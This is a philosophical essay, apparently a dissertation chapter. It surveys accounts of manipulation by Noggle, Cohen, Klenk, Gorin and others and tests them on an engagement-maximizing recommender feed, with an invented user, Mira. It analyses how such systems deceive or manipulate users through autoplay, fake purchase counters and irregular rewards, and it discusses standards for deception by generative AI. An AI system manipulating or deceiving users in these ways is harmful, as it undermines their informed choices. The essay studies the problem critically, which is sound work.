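Barnhill's published chapter tests this reading with Maria, an extreme narcissist who has no opinion about what is rationally or morally ideal for other people. She cannot lead anyone away from an ideal that she does not have. Werner adds Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when their beliefs, desires and emotions serve his interests. He flatters, deceives and frightens people, but on this reading none of it counts as manipulation, because it moves them closer to what he considers ideal. When he occasionally feels sympathy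 and is honest with someone at his own expense, that does count as manipulation, because he believes he is leading her astray. Werner finds the second result even harder to accept than the first. He also points out that Egon's self-serving idea of what is good for others is an extreme form of a common one. The more self-serving people's ideas of this kind are, the less often their conduct will count as manipulation, although one would expect the opposite.

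Noggle's reading runs into both problems when applied to an optimizing system. The only standard in Mira's feed is watch time. If the feed has no view about what is ideal for Mira, it is like Maria, and the reading does not apply to it. If we instead treat the objective as the feed's view of her ideal state, the feed is like Egon. Every successful selection moves her towards more watching, so none counts as manipulation, but a software fault that showed her a soothing lecture and sent her to bed at eleven would. Appealing to the engineers' ideals does not help much, because nobody at the company chose what Mira sees or had a view about what it would do to her.

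Werner describes a later proposal by Noggle to use different standards for different questions. The influencer's ideals remain the standard for deciding whether a particular person is guilty of manipulation, but objective ideals may be better for questions of public policy, such as whether health workers should use nudges. Werner complains that this leaves no systematic link between the two uses of the word "manipulation". The proposal is still helpful for judging preferences. The friend choosing Mira's birthday present isn't trying to find anyone guilty, so he can set aside the influencer's ideals and choose between objective ideals and Mira's own.

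Objective ideals work well for the backpack, because the number of buyers is a matter of fact. They work badly for the clips, because someone who claims to know how much a person ought to enjoy short comedy videos is telling her what to want instead of asking her. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a complaint of this kind by Sarah Skwire against the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who called many sales practices manipulative. Skwire thought they were too quick to suspect manipulation whenever people poorer than themselves made choices they would not have made.

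Using the target's own ideals avoids this. Noggle's objection, that an influencer may not know them, matters less here because the friend can ask Mira what she thinks of the clips. But a person can have poor ideals. Werner mentions people who are irrationally guilt-ridden or submissive. Someone who believes she ought to apologize for everything will find nothing wrong with her wish to make amends, and a manipulator who exploits that belief does not move her away from any ideal she holds.

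### What people would endorse with information and time

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard for AI systems. He wants it not to depend on mental states, because it is controversial whether these systems have any, and a persuasive system can be dangerous either way. He also wants to avoid objective standards. A system that aimed to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people would correctly believe that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney regards that as deception, and he thinks permitting it would in practice promote the beliefs and values of developers and regulators.

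His standard is what the person herself would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has been presented with all the relevant available information and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the question is. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under them.

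Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a diet works, but would put it at 60 per cent after seeing the evidence and thinking it over. An advertisement that lowers her estimate to 20 per cent is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95 per cent, because her estimate is then 35 points away from 60 per cent instead of 30. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney compares options. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that she would regard, from the semi-ideal standpoint, as worse than the one she would have chosen without it.

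The conditions are deliberately modest. The information includes only what is available to humanity as a whole, such as on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well, draws the right conclusions from it, or has unlimited time. Researchers could therefore put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they endorse. They would compare those choices with the ones people make without the AI system and after using it. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, so he suggests training other AI systems to do part of it.

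His definitions are about statements, but they extend naturally to a feed's selections. If someone explained irregular rewards to Mira and she had a free Sunday to think about it, she would probably endorse watching clips for ten minutes and then going to bed. The feed moves her away from that choice night after night. She would presumably also endorse going to a gamelan concert. These results match what her friend would say, without requiring him to decide how good the clips are.

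The backpack case is harder because semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information. If a journalist has revealed that the counter includes automated accounts, Mira under semi-ideal conditions has seen the article and can discount the number. If the company has kept this secret, she still sees the inflated number and has no reason to doubt it. Bad reviews of the bag might put her off, but if there are none, she could endorse buying it, and the fake counter would not count as manipulative. A company could therefore make its counter less likely to count as manipulative by hiding the truth more thoroughly. The obvious fix is to include whatever the company knows. This would make the standard harder for outsiders to apply, but it would not reintroduce any judgment about what Mira ought to value.

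Modest conditions also fail to correct some faults. A guilt-ridden person may read everything relevant, reflect for a month, and still conclude that she has to atone. Tarsney accepts this because he does not want anyone to overrule her. His standard therefore has the same weakness as one based on the target's own ideals, though he at least requires that she be well informed.

### Giving in as a mistake

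Trickery accounts have trouble explaining nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, in which the victim often has no false beliefs. Other philosophers have therefore described manipulation as pressure that falls short of force, as when a patient takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers who discuss pressure hold only that some manipulation consists of it. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves it unclear why the same word covers both.

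In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle offers what he calls the Mistake Account, on which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure induces a different mistake, akrasia (weakness of will), in which a person chooses one thing while judging that another would be better. On this account, a man who gives in to emotional blackmail may know all the relevant facts and still make a mistake, because he lets an unpleasant scene count for more than he thinks it should.

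This fits notifications and autoplay well. Suppose Mira has decided to stop at eleven. A notification arrives at 10:55, or the next clip starts before she has put the phone down, and stopping now takes a small effort that continuing does not. She thinks she should go to sleep but watches anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions Michael Cholbi's suggestion that repeated temptation can wear down a person's resistance until she forms intentions that do not reflect her considered values. If so, Mira could ignore four notifications and give in to the fifth. The system would record the extra half-hour as ordinary watch time, but that half-hour is poor evidence of what she prefers on the whole.

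The explanation does not cover every occasion when Mira watches the clips. When she reaches for her phone in a queue at lunchtime, she usually doesn't think she should be doing something else, so she isn't acting against her judgment. Any fault on those occasions lies in the strength of the craving, and Noggle has to rely on his older ideal for desires.

### Cohen's objections and the cluster view

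Noggle's main opponent is the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, Cohen argues that people can manipulate someone who makes no mistake. *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* (De Marco and Davies, 2026) presents four articles in which Noggle and Cohen defend their views and reply to each other, including Noggle's "The Mistake Account of Manipulation".

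In one of Cohen's cases, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C, and finally D, with reasonable arguments at every step. In another, a beggar waits until a father who often gives to charity is buying expensive chocolates in front of his children, and only then asks for money. The father gives, as his values recommend. Cohen also uses Barnhill's case of a couple arguing about a camping trip. One of them asks the children who wants to go, the children cheer, and the other parent sensibly decides not to disappoint them.

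Barnhill treats the camping trip separately, as manipulation of a situation, because the partner changed the circumstances until going really was the best response. Cohen thinks the line between changing a person and changing her circumstances is too blurred to support this distinction. A feed is a good example, because it influences people by arranging what they see.

These are strong counterexamples to the theory as an account of what "manipulation" means, but they do much less damage to the idea that mistakes are what discredit a preference. Gabby had no objection to D in the first place, and she heard good arguments for it. The father is glad to help. The reluctant parent agrees to go camping without coming to like it, and would say so. A friend would have no grounds in any of these cases to set aside what the person says she wants, even if the person has every right to be annoyed. A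 feed that led Mira to gamelan by way of jazz drumming and then Javanese dance would have used something like Daphne's method, and that would not count against her love of the music.

Noggle and Cohen also disagree about cafeterias, and their disagreement matters for every ranked list. Noggle holds that a customer who takes the salad because it is at eye level is responding to an irrelevant feature, so the placement is a kind of trickery. Cohen replies that nobody can attend to everything, and that taking something decent from the front of the shelf is sensible on a short lunch break. If Noggle is right, Mira made a mistake when she first watched gamelan because it was at the top of her feed. Cohen's view is more plausible, because Mira had little to lose by trying the first recording and could stop whenever she liked.

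Cohen concludes that manipulation has no definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia, in an entry written by Noggle himself, describes his alternative as a cluster concept. Instances of influence resemble clear examples of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree, and there is no sharp boundary. What unites them is a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. Cohen lists six features that make the metaphor more apt, none of them necessary. Applied to Mira, they give roughly these results:

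| Feature | Gamelan | Clips | Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intends to operate her like a mechanism | No | No | No |
| The influence gets inside her head | Slightly | Yes | Somewhat |
| It exploits a psychological vulnerability | Hardly | Yes | Somewhat, her trust in other buyers |
| It is not transparent | In its details | In part | Yes |
| It has effects she does not want | No | Yes | Yes, if the other bag was better |
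| It departs from what one would expect | No | Somewhat | Yes |

The gamelan is clearly the least manipulative of the three. Whether the clips or the backpack comes next depends on how much weight each feature gets, and the cluster view doesn't specify the weights. The view realistically allows for borderline cases, and it can describe a feed that is slightly manipulative and becomes more so after a software update.

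However, how manipulative an influence was does not determine how much to doubt the resulting preference. Cohen thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad, since it includes soothing a nervous guest so that a dinner goes well. The guest's enjoyment of the evening is still genuine. If Mira learned that the counter was false and still wanted the backpack because it fitted her laptop, the influence would score as high as before, but her friend could go ahead and buy the backpack.

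## Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Bypassing and trickery accounts both depend on something that happened to Mira, either an influence she could not see or a mistake she made. Other philosophers ask why the influencer chose that way of influencing her. A liar and a flatterer may do different things to their targets, but neither chooses words to show the target what she has reason to do. This approach looks promising for optimizing systems because we already know that Mira's feed selects videos to maximize how long she watches.

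### From causal levers to indifference

In a 1995 essay on politics, Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". This is hard to reconcile with her own definition of a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good. Gorin points out in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* that someone who cares only whether a reason works will use a good one whenever it works better, and will then have no bad reason to disguise.

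Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that fails to track reasons, and he does not require it to be disguised. In honest argument, a speaker who notices that her argument is unsound will usually stop, even if her listener accepts it, because she wants him to accept the conclusion for the right reasons. A manipulator has no such motive. If her victim ends up doing what he has good reason to do, Gorin calls it "normative luck".

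Manipulators can fail to track their victims' reasons in different ways. A manipulator may want her victim to do something she knows he has no reason to do. Or he may have a reason to do what she wants, but she doesn't care whether he does. In one of Gorin's cases, an employee tells his boss that her reorganization was brilliant. He believes it, but would have said it anyway because he needs her goodwill after a poor performance review. A manipulator may also care about her victim's reasons but use a means that has no bearing on them, like a doctor who words the risks so that a patient will choose the treatment that is best for him. Gorin thinks the failure to track reasons also makes manipulation morally suspect, though he allows exceptions, such as manipulating a deranged gunman into giving up his weapon.

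All of these cases depend on the influencer's beliefs and motives, and it is doubtful that a program predicting watch time has either. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, credits related ideas to Mills, to Gorin and to Marcia Baron, who holds that a manipulator may be merely reckless. Klenk's own account, however, is easier to apply to software.

Klenk set out an early version of this view in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* in 2020. In 2021, *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* gave two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for manipulation. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Roughly, he would have chosen the method even if it had not revealed her reasons, though he need not think this consciously. She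 may have excellent reasons, and he may know it. Klenk therefore counts it as manipulative when a school puts salad at eye level because its pupils ought to eat better. The school cares about the pupils' reasons, but it does not choose the placement to show them those reasons.

Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that he switched to "indifference" because readers pictured someone lazy, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. In this version, an influence is manipulative if it is directed at a goal and the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain why the means were chosen. Klenk compares manipulators to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters, people who do not care whether what they say is true. Researchers have since tried to measure a similar disregard in language models.

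### A function in place of an intention

The condition about a goal rules out accidents. A very tall man may intimidate people without aiming to, and few would call that manipulation. But if the goal had to be a conscious intention, the condition would also rule out Mira's feed. Klenk therefore allows the goal to be a function, roughly the effect that explains why something is there. When a company makes subscriptions hard to cancel, the function of that design is to lock customers in, whether or not any particular employee intended it. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, has said that its makers asked themselves how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Even in that case, Klenk remarks, the link between anyone's intention and the influence on a particular user is tenuous.

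His main example is YouTube's "watch next" recommender. Its function is to keep viewers engaged, so its influence is directed at a goal, and it is unconstrained in how it reaches that goal. If an extremist video will keep a viewer on the site, the system offers it, and whether the video shows her any reason to watch plays no part in explaining why. Both conditions hold even if nobody intended her to see that video.

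Klenk makes a similar point about website tools that test several designs and automatically adopt the most effective one. A shopkeeper who switches on such a tool may end up with a deceptive page that he never asked for. An account of manipulation as trickery does not cover him if it requires an intention to trick, but he was indifferent to how the page would influence people. The inflated purchase counter in Mira's feed came about in much the same way.

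### A counterfactual test

Applying the account requires some way to tell what explains a choice. Klenk suggests asking what would have happened otherwise, and his example is the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends. Would the designers have chosen these reminders even if they had not revealed any reasons for being mindful? If so, perhaps because reminders increase use of the app, they are manipulative. (The article gives "no" as the incriminating answer, but the argument requires "yes".)

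The question needs refining. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who does not care about the environment but finds that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. Klenk regards her as a manipulator. But suppose these voters respond only to good arguments. Speeches that revealed no reasons would have won no votes, so she would have given different speeches. She therefore passes the test as it stands, even though she is still indifferent to reasons.

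Klenk considers a more extreme case, in which the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him proofs. Every available method then reveals reasons, so nobody could count as manipulating him. Klenk adds a requirement that the chosen method would reveal reasons, but a proof also meets that requirement, so adding it does not seem to help.

A better remedy is to hold the effect constant by asking whether the politician would have been equally content to give speeches that revealed no reasons but won just as many votes. For a feed, the test is whether it would still have shown this item if the item had revealed no reasons but had held the viewer's attention equally well.

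Suppose Mira's feed predicts that she will watch a gamelan recording for nine minutes. She would also watch a video of a man carrying a tower of plates across a room for nine minutes, but only to see whether he drops them. The feed gives both the same score, and if she would watch the plates for ten seconds longer, it would show her that video instead. So the feed fails the test even when it shows her good music. It fails with the clips because it would replace them with anything she would watch for longer. It also fails with the backpack, since the testing software would keep any counter, true or false, that had the same effect on viewing.

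When watch time is the only term in the formula, the answer is the same for everything the feed could show Mira, from a physics lecture to a fake counter. It therefore doesn't help a friend who is happy to buy her gamelan tickets but hesitates over the backpack.

Klenk has proposed another check that would give different results. It compares what the system showed with what someone aiming to reveal reasons to this user would have chosen, and treats a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. Someone with that aim might well have picked the same gamelan recordings, but would be unlikely to have picked hours of two-star clips and would have dropped the false counter. This result fits the friend's judgment much better, but only because the check depends on what the feed showed and not on why. The politician with the good arguments would pass it. Klenk offers the comparison only as an indicator,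 which is all it can be on an account that defines manipulation by indifference.

### Whether every engagement-driven system manipulates

Klenk largely accepts that a system which only maximizes engagement manipulates people whatever it shows them. He argued in 2020 that the aim of maximizing engagement crowds out the aim of revealing reasons, so one can know in advance that such systems are manipulative. This holds even when a system gives reasons as a means to engagement. For example, the nutrition app Cronometer emails users to say that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. That may be a reason to log one, but if the company gives it only because it works, Klenk does not count the company as aiming to reveal reasons.

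To show that the aims conflict, he compares them to intending both to leave a room and to stay in it. The comparison is too strong, because a feed could exclude everything that fails some standard of reason-giving and then rank the rest by watch time, just as a traveller can look for the cheapest flight among those that leave after noon. The argument establishes only that a system whose sole criterion is watch time cannot also apply a standard of reason-giving.

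He also doubted that software could aim to reveal reasons, since it works with correlations between users' traits and does not grasp what a reason is. If so, recommendations would be manipulative however the company designed the system. By 2024, Klenk was treating this implication as a risk for his account, because it would blur a boundary that plausibly exists between legitimate and illegitimate uses of AI. The doubt also fits poorly with his own use of functions. If a cancellation page can have the function of locking customers in without understanding what a customer is, a feed could presumably have the function of revealing reasons without understanding what a reason is.

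Real feeds are harder to classify than Mira's. If a platform penalizes clickbait partly because clickbait misleads people about what they will see, engagement does not fully explain the ranking. Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or is not, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. He does not seem to specify how large a part the purpose of revealing reasons must play.

On this account, much ordinary behavior also counts as manipulation. One of Klenk's examples is a mother who promises her son chocolate the next day if he goes to bed now. She does not show him why sleep is good for him, but she openly gives him a reason to go to bed. If that is manipulation, it is unclear why paying someone wages is not.

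Klenk concedes that his account classifies very many commercial dealings as manipulative, but he replies that this is not necessarily a problem, because he does not use "manipulative" to mean "problematic". At most, he sees a slight blemish in manipulating someone when persuasion would have worked as well. This reply protects the definition, since it is not absurd to call a harmless sale manipulative in so thin a sense. But it also means that the label alone gives Mira's friend no grounds for doubting a preference.

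Sellers who give sound reasons only because sound reasons sell are a borderline case. Suppose a shop assistant truthfully tells a customer that a boot is waterproof and easy to repair. By Klenk's standard, whether she is manipulating him depends on whether she would have flattered him just as readily if flattery had sold as many boots. Yet Klenk says a marketer is not manipulative if he puts up a poster outlining the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the goals of everyone who passes it. The verdicts are consistent if the marketer chose the poster because it shows people those benefits. So a seller can be after money and still avoid manipulation, provided she is committed to showing customers their reasons. But a customer hears the same facts about the boot from an indifferent assistant as from a committed one, and those facts give him equally good reason to want it.

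### Tastes in music and food

Klenk can partly avoid counting nearly every influence on taste as manipulation, even though reasons seem to play little part in liking music or soup, because he understands revealing reasons broadly. An influence reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to act, think or feel as she has reason to, because she recognizes the reason. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, and so, presumably, can a performance. Playing gamelan music for Mira until she can hear how the parts interlock probably shows her more of what there is to like than an essay would. This is very different from one of Gorin's cases, in which someone puts on upbeat music because he knows it will make you tap your foot.

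Klenk does not seem to have applied the idea to tastes directly, and tastes make the counterfactual test hard to use. Food often makes people want more because it tastes good, which is also a reason to want it. It is difficult to imagine a soup that gives nobody a reason to eat it but sells just as well. Mira's clips come closer, since they keep her watching for two hours and she gives them two stars. Still, a funny clip reveals that it is funny, much as a spoonful of soup reveals its taste. If that is enough to reveal a reason, almost anything enjoyable does so merely by appearing on the screen. Otherwise, the account needs some standard for how much reason a taste requires.

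### Influences and the preferences they leave behind

The two conditions are about acting manipulatively. Klenk (2022) acknowledges in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that his account of manipulative influence illustrates "next to nothing about the manipulatee". He proposes a separate account for the target's side, on which behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He also points out that a manipulated belief can be true. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief in her guilt would have been true, even though Iago's scheming produced it.

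A preference usually has several influences behind it, and the account can classify some as manipulative and others as not. The feed picked the gamelan recordings for their watch time, but the musicians may have posted them so that people could hear what is good in the music. If so, Mira's love of gamelan depends on both a manipulative influence and a non-manipulative one, and Klenk's conditions do not determine which matters more.

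Gorin's idea of normative luck helps to separate the feed's selection from Mira's listening. The selection did not track reasons, so it was lucky for Mira that a recording worth hearing was also one that people watch to the end. Her later enjoyment was much less a matter of luck, because her listening tracked reasons and her enjoyment grew as she noticed more in the playing.

An influence can also pass the test and still produce a poor preference. The friend who recommended a supplement didn't know that the study he relied on was fraudulent. He was not indifferent to reasons, since he meant to show the customer a reason to take the supplement, but that does not make her wish for it any better founded.

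### Adding considered judgments to the objective

Suppose the company wants its feed to stop being manipulative in Klenk's sense. It could ask users the next morning whether what they watched was worth their time, train a model to predict their answers, and add the prediction to the score:

Score = expected minutes watched + w · (predicted judgment, from 0 to 1)

Here w is the weight on users' considered judgments. Suppose a gamelan recording has an expected 9 minutes and a predicted judgment of 0.9, while a run of short clips has 14 minutes and 0.3. If w is 5, the clips score 15.5 and the recording 13.5, but if w is 10, the recording scores 18 and the clips 17.

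With the higher weight, the feed may pass the counterfactual test for the gamelan. A recording that held Mira for nine minutes but gave her no reason to watch would presumably get a poor judgment the next morning. With a judgment of 0.3, it would score 12 and rank below the clips. The merits of the music now help explain why she sees it.

But the feed would still favour anything that raised her judgment by other means. If the videos about busy people needing to switch off raised her predicted judgment of the clips from 0.3 to 0.8, the clips would score 22 and rank above the music, although she had learned nothing true about them. Even if the company asked a better question, or asked it after a month, the system would still select for her answer, which might not reflect her reasons.

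How closely a record of Mira's considered judgments matches her reasons depends partly on what reasons are. Klenk argues that nobody can infer a person's reasons from her behaviour, because even philosophers who ground reasons in desires mean her considered desires, not whatever she wants at the moment. If reasons are grounded in considered desires, a reliable record of Mira's considered judgments could come close to capturing her reasons, and would certainly be better evidence of them than watch time.

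Klenk's condition, however, is about revealing reasons to Mira. A feed could select exactly what she would endorse on reflection and then autoplay it before she had thought about it. Like the school that puts salad at eye level, the feed would act in line with her reasons without being designed to show them to her. It would still be manipulative on Klenk's account, and if a person did the same for her sake, Gorin would call it paternalistic manipulation. Her friend, though, would have much less cause to worry about the tastes it left her with.

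Whether the company is manipulating Mira may also depend on why it added the new term. If it did so only because satisfied users keep their subscriptions longer, then even a feed that showed Mira her reasons would do so as a means to engagement, which for Klenk is not enough to avoid manipulation. Two companies could therefore run the same formula, show the same videos and leave her with the same tastes, and only one of them would be manipulating her.

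## Whether there can be manipulation without intent

If two companies can run identical feeds and only one of them manipulates its users, the difference must lie in what the people running the feeds intended. Many philosophers would accept this, because they think manipulation requires an intention or some similar state of mind. Mira's feed has a score and a set of predictions, but probably no states of mind. So either feeds like hers cannot manipulate anyone, or manipulation requires less than these philosophers think.

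### What a manipulator has to intend

Requiring intent rules out accidental cases, such as a tall man who intimidates people without meaning to. The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe the usual view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). On this view, a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent, someone who makes their own decisions.

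Marcia Baron's version of this view requires little intent. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks a manipulator must intend to influence someone but need not intend to manipulate, and the intention can be unconscious. Influence becomes manipulation when the person is reckless about the means. A manager who wants his team to accept a merger and says whatever seems likely to work would be manipulating them, even if he never thinks of himself as misleading anyone.

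Baron's account grew out of her earlier work on manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a fault of character at one extreme with a virtue in the middle. Manipulative people steer others too much, in the wrong ways or towards the wrong ends. People with the opposite vice steer too little, like a host who lets a drunk guest drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that steering too much is not always manipulation, since someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop isn't manipulating anyone.

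Kate Manne weakens the requirement further with the case of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives when she thinks they pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty. As Manne describes the case, it is plausible both that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty and that she does not consciously intend to. Manne adds that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

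A philosopher who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but would also have to say that small children rarely manipulate their parents, since the children are too young to form complicated intentions. People with certain personality disorders raise a similar problem, because some of them manipulate others habitually and it is unclear how much they intend to. According to the encyclopedia, it is counterintuitive to say that such people cannot manipulate, even if their condition makes them less blameworthy.

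Still, Joan has a mind, and an unconscious wish for attention may well motivate her gifts. Her case suggests that people can manipulate others without knowing it, but it does not show that something without any wishes can manipulate.

Allen Wood comes closer to that conclusion, because he allows for manipulation without a manipulator. The encyclopedia links his work to the Marxist idea of ideology, in which workers come to hold beliefs that help others exploit them. Nobody has to plan this. Suppose a hundred local newspapers each print whatever sells, and their readers gradually come to believe that crime is rising when it is falling. No editor aimed at that result, yet it seems fair to call the readers manipulated. But people pick up unfounded beliefs and unhelpful desires from many sources, so anyone who follows Wood needs a way other than intent to tell manipulation from ordinary bad influence.

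### Why the effect alone is too broad

Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. The engineer does not foresee that, after some training, the algorithm will show Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive but cannot look away, and both groups click.

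The algorithm seems to have manipulated at least the repelled viewers. This cannot be shorthand for saying that the engineer manipulated them, because the engineer was not trying to. One could object that the company would soon notice what the algorithm was showing. If somebody there then left it running, Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness would fit quite well. But this does not cover the weeks before anyone noticed, when the videos affected viewers in the same way.

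Pepp and colleagues reject the simple definition of manipulation as any influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making, whether or not anyone intends it. Their counterexample is Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the early days. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

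Such an influence can even come from something that isn't alive. Suppose a walker mistakes a streak of mud across the path for a snake, panics, and gives up a walk she had looked forward to. Her belief is false and her fear is unfitting, so she falls short of Noggle's ideals, but nobody would say the mud manipulated her.

### The explanatory condition

In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp and colleagues keep the focus on the influence but add a condition about why it occurs. If something an entity X does, or some feature it has, influences another entity Y in a certain way, this is manipulation only if X's behaviour or feature is "partly explained by its tendency to have that influence" on Y, or on others relevantly like Y. X may be a person, an animal, an institution or a machine. Graff (2025) quotes the condition in full in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*.

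The words "only if" make this condition necessary but not sufficient for manipulation. Much honest teaching also meets it, since teachers repeat a good explanation partly because it tends to help students understand. Manipulation also requires the right kind of influence, which in the Cardiff University post is influence that tends to bypass rational decision-making. The tendency need only partly explain why a company uses a design, so the company cannot rule out manipulation by showing that the design also makes its pages load faster. The condition also refers to others like Y, so a feed could manipulate a new user on her first evening with methods that have worked on similar people.

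The stranger at the restaurant does not meet the condition, because his looks have nothing to do with how Daniel is likely to react. Neither does the mud, which rain left on the path. A harmless snake whose coloured bands resemble those of a venomous species seems to meet it, since the bands have persisted partly because they frighten predators. It is natural to ask whether the snake manipulates those predators, because the account expressly includes animals.

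Joan's case depends on what sustains her giving. If she gives more when relatives neglect her, and keeps giving because guilty relatives visit, then the gifts' tendency to cause guilt helps explain her behaviour, whatever she believes her reasons are. If she gives just as much to the niece who visits every Sunday, guilt probably doesn't explain it. One could learn much of this from a list of who received what and when, without discovering her unconscious motives.

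The Instagram algorithm also meets the condition. It shows the far-right videos partly because they tend to make people watch more than they would rationally choose to. The engineer's ignorance does not change this explanation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Klenk, Cardiff University, 2024) similarly distinguishes accidental influence from influence that results from a system's function.

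Mira's feed includes gamelan recordings partly because they tend to hold the attention of people like her, so their influence on her viewing helps explain why they are there. That explanation has the right form for manipulation, but the influence isn't manipulative, because the recordings hold her attention through what she hears in the music, and her reason is fully engaged when she follows the interlocking parts.

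Strictly speaking, the condition may hold for Mira's belief about how many people bought the backpack but fail for the desire that belief produced. The testing software kept the inflated counter because of its effect on viewing, and presumably a high number impresses viewers only if they believe it. So the counter is there partly because it tends to give people a false belief. But her feed raises watch time and gains nothing from sales, so her desire for the bag is a side effect that doesn't help explain why the counter is there, unless wanting the bag also keeps people watching. This makes no difference to her friend, since the desire rests on a false number either way.

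For the clips, the answer depends on why the funny ones appear at irregular intervals, which the story doesn't say. Perhaps most clips are dull, and the feed ranks each one by how long Mira is likely to watch it. The funny clips then appear irregularly because they are scarce, and the craving this produces doesn't help explain the spacing. Alternatively, the system may have tried several mixtures of good and dull clips and kept the one that brought people back most often, in which case the craving does help explain the spacing. Both histories could leave Mira with the same craving for the same clips.

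In both histories, the feed will use the craving once it exists, by showing her more clips. But the explanatory condition is met only if the feed selects an arrangement partly because it tends to produce or strengthen the craving. To find out whether it does, one has to ask what the system would have done if the arrangement had not had that effect. Formal definitions of incentive and intent are attempts to make this comparison precise.

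### Analysis, loose talk or a new concept

Pepp and colleagues consider three ways of understanding the claim that machines can manipulate. One is as an analysis of the concept people already have, which would be correct only if competent speakers, after thinking about cases like the Instagram algorithm, would agree that manipulation does not require intent. Pundits and activists say that algorithms manipulate us, but this is fairly weak evidence that speakers would agree, because people also say that a printer hates them without meaning it literally.

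Calling an algorithm manipulative could also be useful loose talk. On this view, manipulation strictly requires intent, but the word is a convenient label for an influence that works as a manipulator's would. People speak this way when they say that a plant is trying to reach the light, and it rarely misleads anyone.

Or it could be a proposal to revise the concept for a purpose. Astronomers did something like this in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto instead of describing what everyone already meant by the word. Here the purpose would be to deal with online influence, and the Cardiff post explains why a concept without intent might help. Algorithms that appear to manipulate people threaten their autonomy and well-being, and we want to prevent this and to know who is responsible. If the algorithm is the manipulator, we can stop looking for an engineer to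 blame and require companies to take precautions before they release it.

The argument for revision is probably the best of the three, although one could require the same precautions without calling the influence manipulation. Sven Nyholm calls it "manipulation-like" influence, which lets him keep intent as part of manipulation proper and still acknowledge what the technology does. Mira's friend does not need to choose between these terms. If the fake counter misled her in a manipulation-like way, her wish for the backpack is no better founded than if it had manipulated her in the full sense.

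The choice of label matters more when a rule depends on it. If a contract or statute prohibited only "manipulation", a company could reply that no one intended the effect and that its feed was at most manipulation-like. Its critics would then have to argue about whether manipulation requires intent before they could address the feed itself.

### Alice, Sharely and Brandon

Graff examines the problem through an invented case. One evening Alice opens Sharely, a social network owned by a company called Telos. She sees photo after photo of friends at parties and becomes unhappy about spending so many evenings at home. Then she sees an advertisement for a ticket seller, clicks on it, and finds a concert by a band she vaguely likes. She asks her friend Brandon to come and buys two tickets. Sharely's algorithm increases time on the site and clicks on advertisements, and it has learned that people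 like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

In a second version, there is no advertisement. Brandon messages Alice to ask her to the concert when she happens to be feeling insecure. She may decide just as badly as before, but Brandon knows nothing about her mood, so he has not manipulated her. A theory that requires intent gets this right. So does the explanatory condition, because he would have sent the same message at the same moment even if it had no such effect on her.

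If manipulation requires intent, it is hard to say who at Sharely had it. The intention might belong to Telos as a company, but most philosophers who write about group intentions trace them back to individuals. One could instead attribute an intention to Telos whenever doing so best explains what it does and says. Graff objects that companies control their public statements too carefully for those statements to be good evidence of intent. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen find signs of a manipulative attitude in Google's advice to developers to consider several ways of making money from an app, but as Graff points out, the advice does not mention any particular way of influencing users.

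The intention may not belong to individual staff members either, because an organization can sometimes foresee a harm that no individual in it could reasonably have foreseen. At Telos, one team might build the part that ranks photos, another the part that places advertisements, and a third the part that measures clicks, without anyone considering how the combined system affects someone like Alice. Graff thinks that people who want to restrain platforms should not rest their case on the algorithm's intentions either, because whether algorithms can have intentions is too controversial.

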